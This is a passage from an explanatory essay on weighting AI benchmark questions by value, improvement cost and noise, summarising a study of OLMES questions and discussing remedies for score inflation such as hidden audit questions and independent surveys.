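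M is a table of numbers with one row and one column for each question. It equals AC⁻¹Aᵀ, where A records how much each training activity raises each score and C records what the activities cost. A raised −1 means the matrix version of division. An entry in M is large when the same cheap activity raises the scores on both the row's question and the column's question. Σ has the same layout as M.

With one question, M becomes a single number x and Σ becomes s, so the formula is:

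v* = xw / (x + rs)

If the lab doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the best weight is simply w, the question's value to society. Otherwise the designer should give less weight to a question that is noisy or hard to improve. The designer chooses v to maximise the value of the improvement minus the lab's costs and the burden of risk:

Net benefit = wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2

Suppose w and r are both 1.

| Question | x | s | Best weight | Net benefit at best weight | Net benefit at weight 1 |
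|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to improve, steady scores | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy to improve, noisy scores | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard to improve, noisy scores | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

The three questions are equally valuable to society, but the best weight for the first is four times the best weight for the third. Giving the third question its full weight creates a burden of risk that outweighs the benefit of the improvement.

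The result changes somewhat when two labs compete and only the winner's model is used. The formula has the same form, but a different number, which can be negative, replaces r. If the prize for winning is large enough, it can be right to give noisy questions extra weight, probably because they discourage labs from spending too much on the competition.

The model does not account for score inflation. It counts every expected rise in a question's score as a real gain, so a lab that trained on the answers would appear to have created value. It also gives no value to skills outside the benchmark, although the neglect of unmeasured work was central to Holmstrom and Milgrom's original model. The formula can therefore help designers decide which skills to reward, but not how to prevent score inflation.

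Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, cost of improvement and noise for questions in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU. They based value on a survey of 1,500 workers about where they wanted AI to take over tasks or help with them. They report four findings:

- Few questions matched what workers wanted. Only 6% of the links between questions and work activities led to activities where workers welcomed AI in both roles, while 27–29% led to activities where they wanted little or no AI.
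- General-knowledge questions beat mathematics questions on this measure of value. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in the comparison, at least one general-knowledge question did better.
- Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning 35.4% and pretraining 14.3%. The questions best improved by pretraining typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those best improved by fine-tuning. Equal weights may therefore push labs towards whatever fine-tuning can fix.
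- Some benchmarks were much noisier than others. HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, had about three times as much unexplained noise as MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty. Its designers chose wrong endings that would fool weak models, so a small change in a model can change its answer.

The evidence comes from very small models. The cost estimates use a model family with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the noise estimates use a different family with 410 million. Leading models are several orders of magnitude larger, and Haupt and colleagues say they don't know which way the difference would bias the results.

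Estimates of how easily a model can improve on individual questions are also very uncertain. A HellaSwag question about teaching tricks to dogs ranked 1,489th easiest to improve on, but its true rank could be anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd. Even the broader finding about fine-tuning needs care, because the fine-tuning data consisted of mathematics problems. If those problems helped a model answer a question about dogs, the improvement may have come more from learning the expected answer format than from learning about dogs.

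Haupt and colleagues looked at value, cost and noise separately. They didn't choose a value for r or calculate the best weights for a real benchmark, so nobody yet knows how far those weights would differ from equal ones.

### Which remedies could AI benchmarks borrow?

Hidden audit questions could be easier to use in AI than in New York's schools. Koretz and Béguin's main difficulty was knowing how hard the audit questions would have been before teachers adapted to the test. AI researchers can often test such questions on an old model that hasn't changed since its release.

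Suppose a model from before the benchmark existed gets 50% of the ordinary questions right and 44% of the audit questions, so the audit questions are 6 points harder for it. If a new model scores 80% and 66%, its gap is 14 points, and the difference in difficulty explains only 6 of them. This estimate is rough because the difference in difficulty can change as models improve. Schools can't make the same comparison, because they can't retest pupils as they were ten years ago.

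Benchmarks that keep adding questions, such as SWE-rebench, come closest to this design. IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* describes LiveXiv, which adds questions about charts and tables from new scientific papers every month. Keeping questions secret is harder than in schools, because an auditor often has to send them to a model running on the developer's computers.

An independent survey would be the AI equivalent of NAEP. The UK government's AI Security Institute already tracks trends across many models, and METR tests models from several companies. Both have stakes, because people use the results to compare companies. An organisation could reduce the stakes by publishing only the average progress of leading models, without naming any, much as NAEP publishes no results for individual schools. It would still need the companies to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that independent audits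 bring their full benefits only when many companies take part.

Neal proposed separating measurement from incentives. For AI developers, that would mean using one test for marketing and another for tracking progress. The marketing test could use new questions and formats every few months, since customers mainly need to know which current model is best. The progress test would stay secret and comparable over time.

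No organisation seems to have deliberately paired a test that has stakes with one that doesn't, but a similar arrangement has developed informally. Companies advertise their results on public benchmarks, while bodies such as the AI Security Institute run their own tests. Koretz warned that a test without stakes might acquire them, and AI companies could cause this by advertising good results. Whoever runs the test that tracks progress would therefore probably have to leave the models' names out of the results.
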